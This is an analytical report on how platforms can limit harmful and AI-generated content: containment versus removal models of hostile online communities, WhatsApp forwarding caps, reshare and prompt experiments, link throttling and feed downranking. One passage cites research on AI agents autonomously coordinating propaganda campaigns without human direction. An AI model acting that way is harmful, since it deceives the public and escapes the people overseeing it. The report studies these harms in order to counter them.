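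Clustering programs can divide the same network very differently. The three that Masuda used divided the physics citation network into 29, 143 and 681 clusters. With two of them, the largest cluster was so big that content could still reach a substantial part of the network after every bridge was removed. It is sensible to run several programs and first cut the links that all of them place between clusters.

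## A model that compares containment with removal

Research on immunization helps a platform choose which accounts or links to disable, but it does not settle whether to cut a hostile group's links or ban the group. Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024), from Neil Johnson's physics group at George Washington University, address this question with AI-generated material in mind in *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*. They derived a short formula for what each policy would achieve and wrote that "containment may seem the better choice". Whether that conclusion holds depends mostly on the assumptions behind the formulas.

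### A map of communities

Each node on this map is an online community, such as a Telegram channel or Facebook Page, with anywhere from a few members to a few million. The researchers counted a community as hostile if at least 2 of its 20 most recent posts contained hate speech (as the US Department of Justice defines it), extreme nationalism or racial identitarianism. A link means that one community has posted a hyperlink to another, sending members of the first to read and comment in the second. The map also includes ordinary communities that hostile ones link to directly.

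An earlier version, Johnson, Sear and Illari's *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields* (2023), gives the number of platforms as 13. The published paper puts the membership at more than a billion people, but that figure adds up the members of every community, so it probably counts many people more than once.

Hostile communities keep adding links to one another, which merges them into larger clusters. Occasionally a cluster loses its links and breaks up, because moderators have acted or old posts have dropped out of sight. The model simulates merging by picking two communities at random and joining the clusters they belong to. Large clusters therefore merge more often. Two clusters of 50 communities are a hundred times as likely to merge as two clusters of 5.

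In a version of the model with no opponent, the number of clusters of a given size falls off as that size to the power −2.5. *How hate spreads online and why it returns* (Xu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reports that this agrees with measurements of pro-ISIS communities. Many other processes also produce power laws, so the match is only modest support for the mechanism.

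Johnson and colleagues then model an agency of strength A opposing a hostile side of strength B, where strength is the number of communities on each side. The agency could be a coalition of opposing communities or, in the 2023 version, a platform's moderators with detection software. The agency's communities form clusters in the same way, and it can act only when one of its clusters meets a hostile one. Under containment, the larger cluster breaks the smaller one's links, so a smaller hostile cluster splits into single communities, which survive and can link up again. Under removal, the agency bans every community in a smaller hostile cluster, as in the removal of linked accounts described earlier.

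### Containment and the size of clusters

A hostile cluster grows faster the larger it is, because a random pick is more likely to land in it. It may also meet a larger agency cluster, which breaks it up and sends all its members back to the start. Eventually growth and break-up balance out, and the number of clusters of each size stops changing.

A simpler process shows why the result is a power law. Suppose that clusters grow at a rate of g percent a day and that each has a b percent chance a day of breaking up. Few clusters last long enough to become large, and the number with s communities falls off as s to the power −(1 + b/g). The full model is more complicated, because size affects the risk of an encounter too, but Johnson and colleagues also arrive at a power law. Its exponent is

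2 + (A/B)² / (2A/B + 1).

The exponent simplifies to 1 + 1/(1 − p²), where p is the agency's share of the combined strength, A/(A + B). At equal strength, p is 50% and the exponent is 2.33. The exponent reaches 3 when p is about 71%, which means that A is 2.41 times B.

An exponent of 3 matters because above it the variance of cluster size is finite, and that variance affects how far content can travel. If a seed can reach every community in its cluster, its average reach is the mean of the squared cluster sizes divided by the mean size. Below an exponent of 3, only the number of communities in existence limits that average. The table ignores clusters of fewer than 20 communities, a minimum the researchers took from their simulations.

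| A/B | Exponent | Size that 1 cluster in 1,000 exceeds (communities) | Average reach of a seed (communities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 3,600 | no fixed limit |
| 2 | 2.80 | 930 | no fixed limit |
| 2.41 | 3.00 | 630 | no fixed limit |
| 3 | 3.29 | 410 | 90 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 170 | 36 |

Johnson and colleagues write that the chance of very large clusters tends to zero once the agency is more than 2.41 times as strong as the hostile side. The third column shows a gradual decline, with no abrupt change at that threshold. The largest clusters shrink by about a third as the agency grows from 2 to 2.41 times the hostile side's strength, and by another third as it grows to 3 times. When the researchers used numbers from their own map, the variance was infinite both for the hostile communities and for a set of communities that distrust vaccines, so by their estimate no agency is yet strong enough.

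### Removal and the time it takes

For removal, the paper gives the time until no hostile community is left, measured in steps of the model:

T = 2B + ½(A − B) ln[B(A − B)/A].

The formula comes from a model of war. Zhao, Bohorquez and colleagues (2009) developed the model in *Anomalously slow attrition times for asymmetric populations with internal group dynamics* to explain why small forces can hold out for so long, and compared their results with the lengths of real conflicts. At each step, the model picks two individuals at random, and their clusters fight if they come from opposite sides. The smaller cluster disappears and the larger one loses the same number of members. Most clusters are small for most of the war, so each side loses about one member per fight.

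If clusters never break up by themselves, the chance that a step leads to a fight is 2AB/(A + B)², so the average wait for a fight is (A + B)²/(2AB) steps. T is the sum of these waits as the two sides shrink together until B reaches zero.

The combined strength is 300 throughout the table. The formula replaces the sum of the waits with an integral, so its result is too low when few hostile communities remain. For this reason, the table also gives the sum itself.

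| A | B | T from the formula | T from adding the waits | Steps to remove the first 90% | Days, if every community makes one attempt a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 140 | 309 | 315 | 259 | 3.8 |
| 200 | 100 | 396 | 425 | 263 | 2.9 |
| 250 | 50 | 469 | 528 | 292 | 2.4 |
| 290 | 10 | 337 | 425 | 284 | 1.5 |

By the formula, an agency of 250 facing 50 hostile communities takes 50% longer than an agency of 160 facing 140, because opponents are harder to find when they are scarce. At 160 against 140, half of all random pairs are opponents. At 290 against 10, only 6% are, and removing the last hostile community takes about 142 of the 425 steps. T eventually falls again because there are so few hostile communities to remove.

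Removing the last tenth of the hostile side causes most of the delay. The time to remove the first 90% varies little, from 259 to 292 steps. A platform might stop there if the harm grows with views, but the slow removal of the rest matters a great deal if the harm lasts as long as any copy survives.

The paradox also depends on the model allowing only one attempt per step, however many communities there are. Against the same 100 hostile communities, doubling the agency from 200 to 400 raises T from 396 to 848, because the additional agency communities mostly meet one another. Hiring more moderators does not normally slow moderation down. If each remaining community instead makes one attempt a day, the number of attempts grows with the population and the stronger agency always finishes sooner, as the last column shows. Zhao and colleagues found that the peak survived several other changes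 to their model, such as picking clusters regardless of size. They stress that the effect is more than simple dilution, because opponents seek each other out at every step.

### Whether containment is the better choice

Johnson and colleagues judge containment by the sizes of the clusters that persist and removal by the time until nothing persists, and they don't convert one measure into the other. An agency of 250 that removes 50 hostile communities has eliminated 45 of them after 292 steps, but removal scores poorly because the last five take another 236. Under containment, all 50 communities would still be posting to their members, and the agency would have to keep breaking their links indefinitely. A fair comparison needs a common measure, such as how many people see the content over a year.

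The model's conditions for success describe volunteers better than platforms. The agency in the model has no special powers, and under removal it loses a community for each one it bans, so it can't win unless A is larger than B. A counter-movement that argues with extremists might exhaust itself in this way. Telegram, by contrast, loses none of its own channels when it closes one, and it can close a channel much larger than its moderation team. It can also see which channels link to one another, so it doesn't have to find them by chance.

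Removal here means banning whole communities. The model does not include individual posts, so its result does not apply to deleting them. A ban can also remove mostly acceptable content, since a community counts as hostile even if 18 of its last 20 posts are acceptable. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that removal may draw more criticism as censorship, which is a better argument for containment than T is.

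Another problem with counting strength in communities is that the count doesn't reflect the size of each community's audience. If YouTube removed all but the largest of the 26 channels that DFRLab described, it would get 96% of the way to B = 0 but leave up the channel with most of the views.

### What cheap generation changes

The removal formula assumes that nobody replaces a banned community. Zhao and colleagues report that allowing a limited number of new recruits did not change their main conclusions, but generative AI allows many more. The same group had already noted in *Relating the microscopic rules in coalescence-fragmentation models to the macroscopic cluster size* (2008) that few real problems involve a population of fixed size.

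The model can be extended to include replacement. Suppose that an agency of 200 loses nothing when it bans a community, that it faces 100 hostile ones, and that each meeting still removes one. If the hostile side adds a new community every ten steps, its number falls to about 11 and stays there, so T is infinite. If it adds more than one every two steps, it grows without limit, because two random picks are opponents at most half the time. Complete removal is impossible in both cases, but holding the hostile side at 11 may be a good result. Removal would then lead to a steady state, as containment does, and one could compare the two by the clusters that remain.

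Containment weakens more gradually. An agency of 300 facing 100 hostile communities has an exponent of 3.29. If AI tools help the hostile side grow to 125, the exponent drops just below 3, and at 200 it is 2.56. Empty communities count as much as popular ones in the formula, so opening a hundred channels with no followers makes containment appear to fail even though the audience has not changed.

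Clusters in the model also link up at random and at a rate fixed by the formula. But a person who controls fifty communities can relink them the same afternoon they are separated. AI agents may soon do this unprompted, since USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes research on agents that coordinate without human direction. Human movements reconnect too, as the group argued in *Social media cluster dynamics create resilient global hate highways* (2018). Cluster sizes also may not settle down. Fagan, MacKay and Wood (2023) examine models of this family for cycles in *Robustness of steady state and stochastic cyclicity in generalized coalescence-fragmentation models*.

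A platform can also benefit when one operator controls many channels. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, removal took much less time when the weaker side consisted of groups of ten that never merged or broke up. Spam channels with a single operator are more like those groups than like a loose movement, and evidence that they share an operator can lead a platform to all of them at once. The model's unfavorable results for removal therefore apply better to extremist movements than to AI spam.

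### The forecast of daily attacks

Johnson and colleagues also forecast that AI attacks by hostile groups would occur almost daily by mid-2024. They assumed that each gap between attacks is shorter than the last, with the nth lasting τ₁ × n^(−β) days. They took the values from data on cyberattacks and automated attacks on financial markets, and set the first gap, τ₁, at about 100 days, roughly the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar tools.

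The printed inputs don't give that date. The paper puts log β at about 2, and if that means β = 100, the second gap is already far shorter than one second. If β itself is 2, the gaps are 100, 25, 11 and 6 days, falling to one day at the tenth, for a total of 155 days. This also explains why the 2023 version forecast early 2024 from the same inputs. That version appeared in August 2023 and the final paper in January 2024, and adding 155 days to each gives early January and late June 2024. The count therefore seems to start when each version came out, which would make the forecast date depend on the publication date.

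The gaps between attacks also don't follow the assumed curve as regularly as the forecast requires. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* notes that the gaps between fatal attacks in insurgencies and terrorism usually shorten in this way but sometimes lengthen. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* fits a model in which the gaps can shrink, stay the same or grow as a group gains experience.

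The forecast of daily attacks came true in a loose sense. *AI-driven disinformation* reports that in July 2024 US authorities exposed a Russian operation that ran nearly 1,000 fake accounts with a custom AI tool called Meliorator. That many accounts probably posted every day. But the forecast never defined an attack. If a single automated hostile post counts, daily attacks almost certainly began before 2024. If only a large coordinated campaign counts, one exposed operation falls far short of daily attacks.

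The researchers expected hostile groups to prefer basic models such as GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. It was free, ran on a laptop and could imitate the style of extreme communities, while newer models had filters that blocked inflammatory requests. They were right that hostile groups would not need the most advanced systems. But Meliorator's accounts had AI-generated profile pictures and detailed backstories, and DFRLab's channels had synthetic narrators and presenters, none of which GPT-2 can produce. Much better models than GPT-2 now run on a laptop, so hostile groups no longer have to give up quality to avoid filters.

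### A later model with one measure for both policies

The group has continued to use models of merging and break-up, and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) applies them to the behaviour of AI systems themselves. The paper by Xu and colleagues is the most relevant to choosing between policies, because it judges both banning communities and breaking links by whether a new piece of hate content spreads through the whole system.

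Their network has hate communities and non-hate communities that have become connected to them. In the simpler of their two approximations, the reproduction number of the content is roughly

R = (β/γ) × (merging rate / break-up rate),

where β now stands for the chance per step that a community passes the content to another in its cluster, and γ for the chance that it stops passing it on. Breaking links raises the break-up rate and so lowers R directly. Banning hate communities changes the merging rate, because communities of the same type link more readily than communities of different types.

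The first column of results below uses one set of the paper's values, in which links between types form one-fifth as readily as links within a type. The other columns change one assumption at a time.

| Hate communities as a share of the network | R | R with break-ups twice as frequent | R if non-hate communities are half as receptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
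| 10% | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Banning hate communities until they make up half of the network brings R below 1, but banning more of them pushes it above 1 again. In a mixed network, many encounters are between types that seldom link, so clusters stay small. Once one type dominates, large clusters form again. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 communities and concluded that steady bans can succeed at first and then backfire. George Washington University announced the result in *GW Study Shows Why Online Hate Crackdowns Can Backfire* (2026) when it appeared in *Physical Review E*.

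The backfire depends on the basic model's unlikely assumption that non-hate communities take up hate content as readily as hate communities do. At 10%, the content spreads mainly among non-hate communities. A parenting group linked to an extremist channel would surely be more reluctant to take it up. If non-hate communities are only half as receptive, the backfire disappears from this example, as the last column shows. The researchers model such resistance as "digital vaccination" with factual counter-messages, and report that it barely changes the size of the region where content spreads. But in that comparison they also raised β from 0.005 to 0.008, which offsets much of the benefit. Banning most of the hate communities would presumably also disconnect many of the non-hate ones, which are in the model only because of their links to hate communities.

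More frequent break-ups lower R whatever the mixture, so on this measure containment has the advantage Johnson and colleagues expected. But the model does not count the effort either policy takes, and a platform may find it easier to ban a community once than to keep cutting its links. Xu and colleagues also did not estimate the thresholds from data, so a platform that has banned half of its hate communities can't use the model to tell whether the next ban would help.

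## Capping forwarding and slowing links

Platforms can weaken every link at once, which avoids most of the work of finding and re-cutting individual links. A forwarding cap does this by limiting how many people or chats can receive a message in one go (its breadth) or how many successive times users can pass it on (its depth). Link throttling deliberately slows or restricts links from one place online to another.

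### Limits on breadth and depth

A forwarding cap applies to every message regardless of content, so the platform does not have to judge whether a message is harmful. This matters most on WhatsApp, where end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages or running the classifiers and fingerprint checks that other platforms use. WhatsApp needs only a forwarding score on each message, which counts how many times in a row users have passed it on. The app on the sender's phone can use this score to enforce a limit without revealing what the message contains.

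A breadth cap lowers R and stops a cascade only if R falls below 1, whereas a strict depth cap stops every cascade after a fixed number of steps, however contagious the content is. WhatsApp combines the two by lowering its breadth limit from five chats to one after a message has been forwarded five times in a row.

The table compares a strict stop with WhatsApp's rule. It assumes that each copy arriving in a chat leads to R further copies under the five-chat limit, and that everyone who forwards does so to as many chats as the limit allows. Under these assumptions, the one-chat limit cuts R to a fifth.

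| R under the five-chat limit | Average copies per seed if forwarding stops after five steps | Average copies per seed if forwarding continues to one chat at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | 63 | 84 |
| 3 | 364 | 729 |
| 6 | 9,331 | grows with the network |

WhatsApp's rule works nearly as well as a strict stop for mildly contagious messages, but fails once R exceeds 5. In practice it would fail at a lower R, because many people forward to fewer than five chats and the tighter limit changes nothing for them.

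### What WhatsApp changed

Before July 2018, WhatsApp users could forward a message to as many as 256 people or groups, according to MIT Technology Review. After rumours on the app led to mob killings in India, the company lowered the limit to 20 worldwide. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a limit of five chats in India, where the company also removed the quick forward button next to photos and videos. The five-chat limit became global in January 2019. On April 7, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times.

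The limits count chats, and a chat can be a group. When groups had at most 256 members, forwarding a message once could reach about 65,000 people under the original limit, about 5,100 under the 20-chat limit and about 1,300 under the five-chat limit. WhatsApp has since raised the maximum group size to 1,024, according to *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*. Five full groups now hold about 5,100 people, as many as 20 full groups did before. The article adds that WhatsApp's "communities" make it easier to reach several groups at once, and argues that some of the restrictions ended up being for appearances.

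*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) describes the forwarding limits as five groups for most messages and one for those that users have forwarded repeatedly. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*, a tighter rule in 2022 let users send an already forwarded message to only one group chat at a time.

### The 70% figure

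Two weeks after the April 2020 change, WhatsApp said the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70% worldwide, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). WhatsApp had earlier credited its first limits with a 25% fall in all forwards.

Much of the 70% drop may be a direct result of the cap. If people used to forward these messages to 3.3 chats on average, and the same people now forward them to one chat each, the number of messages falls by 70% even if nobody has become more careful. The reduction is still useful because the cap is meant to limit copies, but it does not show that anyone changed their mind about sharing.

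The figure also lacks a comparison group. WhatsApp introduced the limit just after what it called a significant increase in forwarding, and some of that increase might have faded without the limit. Encryption prevents the company from separating false messages from true ones, so nobody knows whether misinformation fell by more or less than 70%. It is also unclear how much of WhatsApp's traffic the limit affected. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for collecting messages from consenting users, found that only about 1% of messages in Indian and Brazilian samples were labelled "forwarded many times". These messages may matter more than their share suggests, because they include the ones that have travelled furthest.

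The count also misses messages whose forwarding score has restarted from zero, for instance when someone saves a video and uploads it again. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) studied about 10 million messages from 1,101 public Brazilian political groups and found that users could easily get around the limits. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% did not carry the label. Some of these copies may have travelled along shorter chains, so the 59% does not measure deliberate evasion. It does show that the label follows a chain of forwards rather than the content. A newly generated variant also starts at zero.

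### A simulation of the caps

An earlier study, *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019), tested the caps in a simulation. The researchers joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and collected messages from the 60 days before each country's election and the 15 days after. They used group membership data to build a network for each country. India's was by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and more than 360,000 users. In the simulation, a user who shares a message sends it to a limited number of groups, where everyone sees it and may share it too. The researchers compared limits of 256, 20 and five groups.

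Their results show a reduction in speed of about a factor of ten, while their conclusion gives a delay of up to a factor of 100 for the five-group limit compared with the original 256. Highly contagious messages still reached almost everybody quickly, partly because groups are large. The median group in Liu and colleagues' later Indian sample had 104 members, so a message sent to five groups of that size reaches about 520 people. If more than one in 520 of them passes it on in the same way, R is above 1. With a limit of one group, the threshold is one in 104, so a message that 2% of its readers forward would still spread.

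In the basic simulation, users never lost interest in a message and could share it long after seeing it, so almost any message eventually reached every connected user. A cap could only delay this. The delay mattered more when the researchers limited how long a message stayed interesting. With the five-group limit, a message had to stay interesting for about 100 steps to reach more than half of users, and about 150 to be shared by nearly all of them.

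In the real data, 80% of the images lasted no more than two days. Slowing spread tenfold could therefore keep many images from reaching most of the network before they stopped circulating. This would be difficult in India, where the researchers used the actual gaps between posts in groups to estimate that a message could reach 60% of users within 200 minutes, even with the five-group limit. The Indian data also contained much automated, spam-like posting, which may have shortened those gaps. Since the study covered only public groups, the results may not apply to the family and work chats that make up most of WhatsApp.

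### How harmful messages spread under the current limits

Liu and colleagues later studied private groups as well, using 5.2 million messages that 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, India, donated from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024. A professional fact-checker examined the 2,019 items from the first three months that WhatsApp had marked as forwarded many times. The researchers could see when an item appeared in each group but not where it came from. They inferred the most likely routes from the timing and estimated the size of the whole cascade by assuming that they had seen 2% of the groups involved.

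| Type of message | Average number of groups that each group passes it to | Steps from first group to last |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 |
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 |
| Harmless, forwarded many times | 3.47 | 4.77 |
| Not checked | 2.85 | 4.50 |

These small differences multiply at every step, so cascades with these dimensions contain roughly 770 groups for misinformation and 170 for unchecked messages. Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as ordinary ones. That comparison is biased toward finding a difference, because the fact-checker looked only at items that had already spread widely. Compared with harmless items that had the same label, harmful ones reached nearly twice as many people.

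The same multiplication helps platforms, since a cap that lowered the first number for misinformation by only a tenth would shrink the cascade by more than a third. But the estimates show that harmful messages still spread widely under the existing limits. There are no comparable estimates from before the limits, so it is impossible to say how much worse the spread would have been without them.

The one-chat limit also affects many harmless messages. In the sample, 1,149 of the 1,777 items that the fact-checker sorted into the table's categories (65%) were greetings, religious messages, local news or other harmless content. That error rate would be terrible if WhatsApp deleted these messages, but the limit only slows them down. Each sender needs just a few extra taps, and this small burden is a large part of the case for caps.

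### Whether caps make messages more accurate

Economists have also argued that caps could improve accuracy as well as reduce volume. *Learning through the grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022) starts from the observation that people change messages as they pass them on. In one of its examples, a tweet inviting people to a "street style shooting" for an advertisement in London became a warning about gunfire within minutes.

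In one model, a message is either "yes" or "no", and each person along the way may drop it, pass it on correctly, or reverse it. Reversals may be more likely in one direction, for example because people prefer alarming news. The final recipients cannot tell how far each message has travelled, and they believe whichever answer arrives more often.

Suppose the truth is "yes", and at each step 15% of the "yes" messages change to "no" and none change back. After one step 85% of messages are still true, after four steps 52%, and after five steps 44%. Long chains are more common than short ones because everyone hears from several people, who each hear from several others. In the paper's example, where each person listens to three others, the recipient hears 58 true messages and 63 false ones. Blocking the longest chains leaves 22 true and 18 false, so most of the messages are now true.

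In this model, a depth cap works better than a breadth cap. If the platform can stop messages at the distance where they become more likely to be false than true, it has no reason to limit breadth. A breadth cap is second best, for platforms that cannot tell whether a message is new or relayed. It helps indirectly, by making long chains rarer relative to short ones. In the paper's example, limiting each person to two sources would leave about 16 true messages and 15 false on average. The example itself shows 19 true and 12 false, which looks better than the depth cap's result, but that reflects a lucky draw of which links remain.

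The best cap depends on how unevenly messages change between true and false. If true messages turn false exactly as often as false ones turn true, messages from any distance are still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and a depth cap has no benefit. If 10% of messages change in one direction and 3% in the other, messages become unreliable after about 7.5 steps. The best breadth cap for those rates lowers R to about 0.82, and in general the best breadth cap never leaves R above 1. Jackson and colleagues note that a platform that profits from traffic would prefer a looser cap than its users need.

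### Content that is false from the start

The argument that forwarding caps improve accuracy depends on people distorting messages as they pass them on. An AI-generated video of a politician is false when it first appears, and forwarding the file does not change it. If true and false content spread equally well, a cap therefore reduces both in equal proportion and leaves the share of accurate messages unchanged. The cap still reduces how many people see the video, which is the main benefit for content whose harm grows with views.

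If false stories are seeded in bulk, a forwarding cap could even increase their share of what people see. Suppose that a true report starts in 10 groups and a false story, rewritten by AI, starts in 1,000, on a network of 100,000 groups where both have an R of 2. Without a cap, both could reach about 80% of the groups. If forwarding stops after five steps, the true report reaches at most about 630 groups, while the false one can still reach tens of thousands. The cap gives a relative advantage to whoever controls the most starting points, because a story that starts in many groups doesn't need to travel far.

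Jackson and colleagues place sources at random in their model, and they say that more complex policies could be needed when people choose where to plant false messages. They also expect caps to discourage such people, since false content loses its chance to go viral. That is plausible if each fake takes a week to make, but much less so if someone can make a thousand in a morning.

A platform needs to limit bulk seeding as well as forwarding. It can cap the number of groups a new account can post to each day, or remove accounts that seed in bulk. WhatsApp suspended 100,000 accounts during Brazil's 2018 election campaign, but coordinated campaigns continued. *From Fake News to Real Protests*, a study of 13 million messages from 1,444 Brazilian political groups between July 2022 and January 2023, describes continuing abuse of WhatsApp despite its forwarding limits.

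### Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to remove all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of a random group of consenting users for three months, while a control group kept the normal feed (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). About 23,000 users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

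Users whose feeds had no reshares saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, gives the share of untrustworthy sources as 6.2% in the control group and 2.5% without reshares. Judging by Iyer's figures, users without reshares spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. They showed no significant shift to other platforms. Friends' posts fell by 10 percentage points as a share of the feed, and posts from groups replaced most of them.

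People who saw no reshared content also knew less about the news. Guess explained that more of this content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The researchers were less sure that the loss of knowledge would hold for Facebook users in general. A cap is easy to apply because it ignores content, but for the same reason it also limits good reporting.

Political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a related experiment from the same election published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources in their feeds by about 70% and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. These results weaken the case for caps as a remedy for polarization. They provide little evidence about scams, because a single convincing video can lead a victim to empty their bank account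 without changing their political attitudes.

The reshare experiment also could not fully measure containment. Facebook hid reshares only from the participants, so a viral post still spread through the rest of the network. Removing reshares for everyone would lower R, and fewer people would receive the post in any form. The effect on exposure and the loss of news could both be considerably larger than in the experiment.

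### Prompts before sharing and automatic pauses

Prompts are milder than caps because they ask people to think before sharing but do not stop them. In 2020, Twitter tested one that appeared when someone was about to retweet an article they had not opened. The company reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and that some then decided not to retweet. From October to December 2020, Twitter also prompted people who tapped "retweet" to add their own comment. Retweets and quote tweets combined fell by 20%, but many of the added comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the change. In early 2021, TikTok reported that sharing of videos with claims fact-checkers could not confirm fell by 24% when the videos carried a warning.

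These figures come from the companies themselves and cover all sharing or all flagged videos, not proven falsehoods specifically. A 20% cut in sharing brings R below 1 for content that started below 1.25, and a 24% cut does so for content that started below about 1.3. Prompts can therefore stop content that is barely spreading, but they make little difference at an R of 3. They also work only on people who hesitate, so they don't affect a script that runs fifty accounts.

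An automatic pause, sometimes called a circuit breaker, suspends resharing of the fastest-spreading posts until someone has checked them. A platform might pause any post that passes 1,000 shares in an hour, for example. Reviewers would have few posts to check, but those few can draw much of the engagement with harmful content. A few dozen viral posts drew nearly half of the engagement with everything that Facebook removed in the weeks before the Capitol attack.

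Melo and colleagues' 2019 simulation also supports a pause. At around 50 steps, many users had seen a message but had not yet shared it, and the researchers suggested disabling forwarding for suspect messages at that point. This is difficult on WhatsApp, because the app can count how many times a message has been forwarded in one chain but not the total number of copies. The article on Brazilian elections describes a partial solution, in which each phone would store fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have debunked, and the app would warn the user or limit sharing when it found a match. This would preserve encryption, but a new variant of an image would not match.

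There is less evidence from real platforms on pauses than on prompts. The main risk of pauses is that they delay true news, which can also spread fast. In October 2020, Facebook limited the distribution of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company should not have done so. Pauses can also miss content generated in bulk. A thousand variants with 900 shares each would total 900,000 shares without any of them reaching a limit of 1,000. To catch them, a platform would have to count the combined shares of everything that leads to the same web address or phone number.

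### Slowing links to other sites

The hyperlinks between hostile communities on Johnson and colleagues' map often lead from one platform to another, and forwarding caps don't affect them. A platform can delay opening the link, show a warning page first, or refuse to make the address clickable. Each measure makes content and people less likely to move between the communities, without deleting either one. A short delay could matter, because Google reported in 2016 that people abandoned 53% of visits to mobile pages that took more than three seconds to load.

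The best-known case of link throttling was unrelated to harmful content. X sends every link through its own shortening service, which lets it delay clicks. In August 2023, *The Washington Post* found that X was delaying links to *The New York Times*, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Bluesky and Substack by about five seconds. Several were X's competitors, and Elon Musk, X's owner, had publicly attacked others. X began to lift some of the delays on the day the story appeared. A month later, the news organization The Markup still measured delays of about 2.5 seconds on links to four competitors.

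These tests measured only the delay, so nobody outside X knows how many readers gave up. The delay reduced visits to publishers' sites and harmed rival platforms. It also harmed users, who could reasonably have blamed the slow site instead of X. Throttling is easier to abuse than a forwarding cap because users notice when they can forward to only five chats, but a delay of a few seconds looks like a bad connection. The platform can also apply the delay to whichever sites it chooses.

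In August 2023, Meta completely blocked news links on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in response to a law that would have made it pay publishers. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, reported that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and that about 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. The block began during a severe wildfire season, and people in towns under evacuation orders could not share news articles about the fires on Facebook.

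## Downranking and exclusion from recommendations

Forwarding caps and link delays limit sharing between users, but the platform's own feed also spreads content. A platform can limit that spread by placing an item lower in the feed, which is called downranking or demotion. Exclusion from recommendations goes further by keeping the item from people who do not already follow the account that posted it.

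### How a feed scores a post

When someone opens a feed, the software collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. It predicts how likely the person is to like, reply to or report each post, among other reactions. It then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. If we ignore other reactions, a post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.27 − 0.037, or about 0.28.

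A demotion multiplies the score by a number below 1. Twitter's code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the reader did not follow by 0.75, which would lower this post's score to 0.21. A platform can do the same to posts that a classifier flags as possible spam. Some demotions affect only one person's feed. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, users can stop Instagram from suggesting an author's posts, and the system then also tries to demote similar posts.

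Exclusion amounts to multiplying the score by zero for everyone who does not follow the account. Followers can still see the post and share it. In the earlier example of a video with an R of 1.1, exclusion removes the 0.6 that comes from recommendations, which leaves an R of 0.5 and shrinks the average cascade to two shares. But an account with 5 million followers can still reach all of them, and a post whose R through follower links alone is above 1 will keep spreading.

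### Why halving the score does not halve the views

A post's score matters only relative to the other posts in the same feed. Suppose five people each scroll far enough to see every post that scores above 30. An ordinary scam video scores 130, 90, 70, 55 and 40 in their five feeds, and a more gripping one scores twice as high in each.

| Cut in score | People who see the ordinary video | People who see the gripping video |
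|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 70% | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the ranking score reduces the ordinary video's views by 40% but doesn't reduce the gripping one's. A demotion that works on average may therefore fail on the posts most likely to go viral. If a company announces that it demotes some type of content by 50%, outsiders can't tell how many fewer people will see it.

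The effect on a whole cascade can be larger than the effect on views. If an ordinary video has an R of 1.5, meaning each share leads to 1.5 more on average, and shares fall in proportion to views, then losing 40% of its views lowers R to 0.9. The average cascade then ends after about ten shares instead of growing.

Demotion also works only if there are better posts to replace the bad ones. If a user sees 20 posts chosen from only 100 candidates, and 90 of those are AI spam, at least 10 of the 20 will be spam however severe the demotion. The platform would have to exclude the spam or find more candidates that aren't spam.

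### What platforms limited in 2026

In the spring of 2025, about two-thirds of the 40 platforms studied in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* had explicit rules for AI material. Most of these platforms applied their existing content rules to it or addressed disclosure. In 2026 several companies also tied an item's reach to whether AI had made it.

| Platform | What triggers the limit | What the creator is told | How to reverse it |
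|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic AI images, video or audio without a label | A notification that reach is limited | Add the label or request a review |
| Snapchat | A video made wholly by AI | No notice announced | No appeal announced |
| LinkedIn | A post that seems AI-generated and contains little opinion | Unclear | Unclear |
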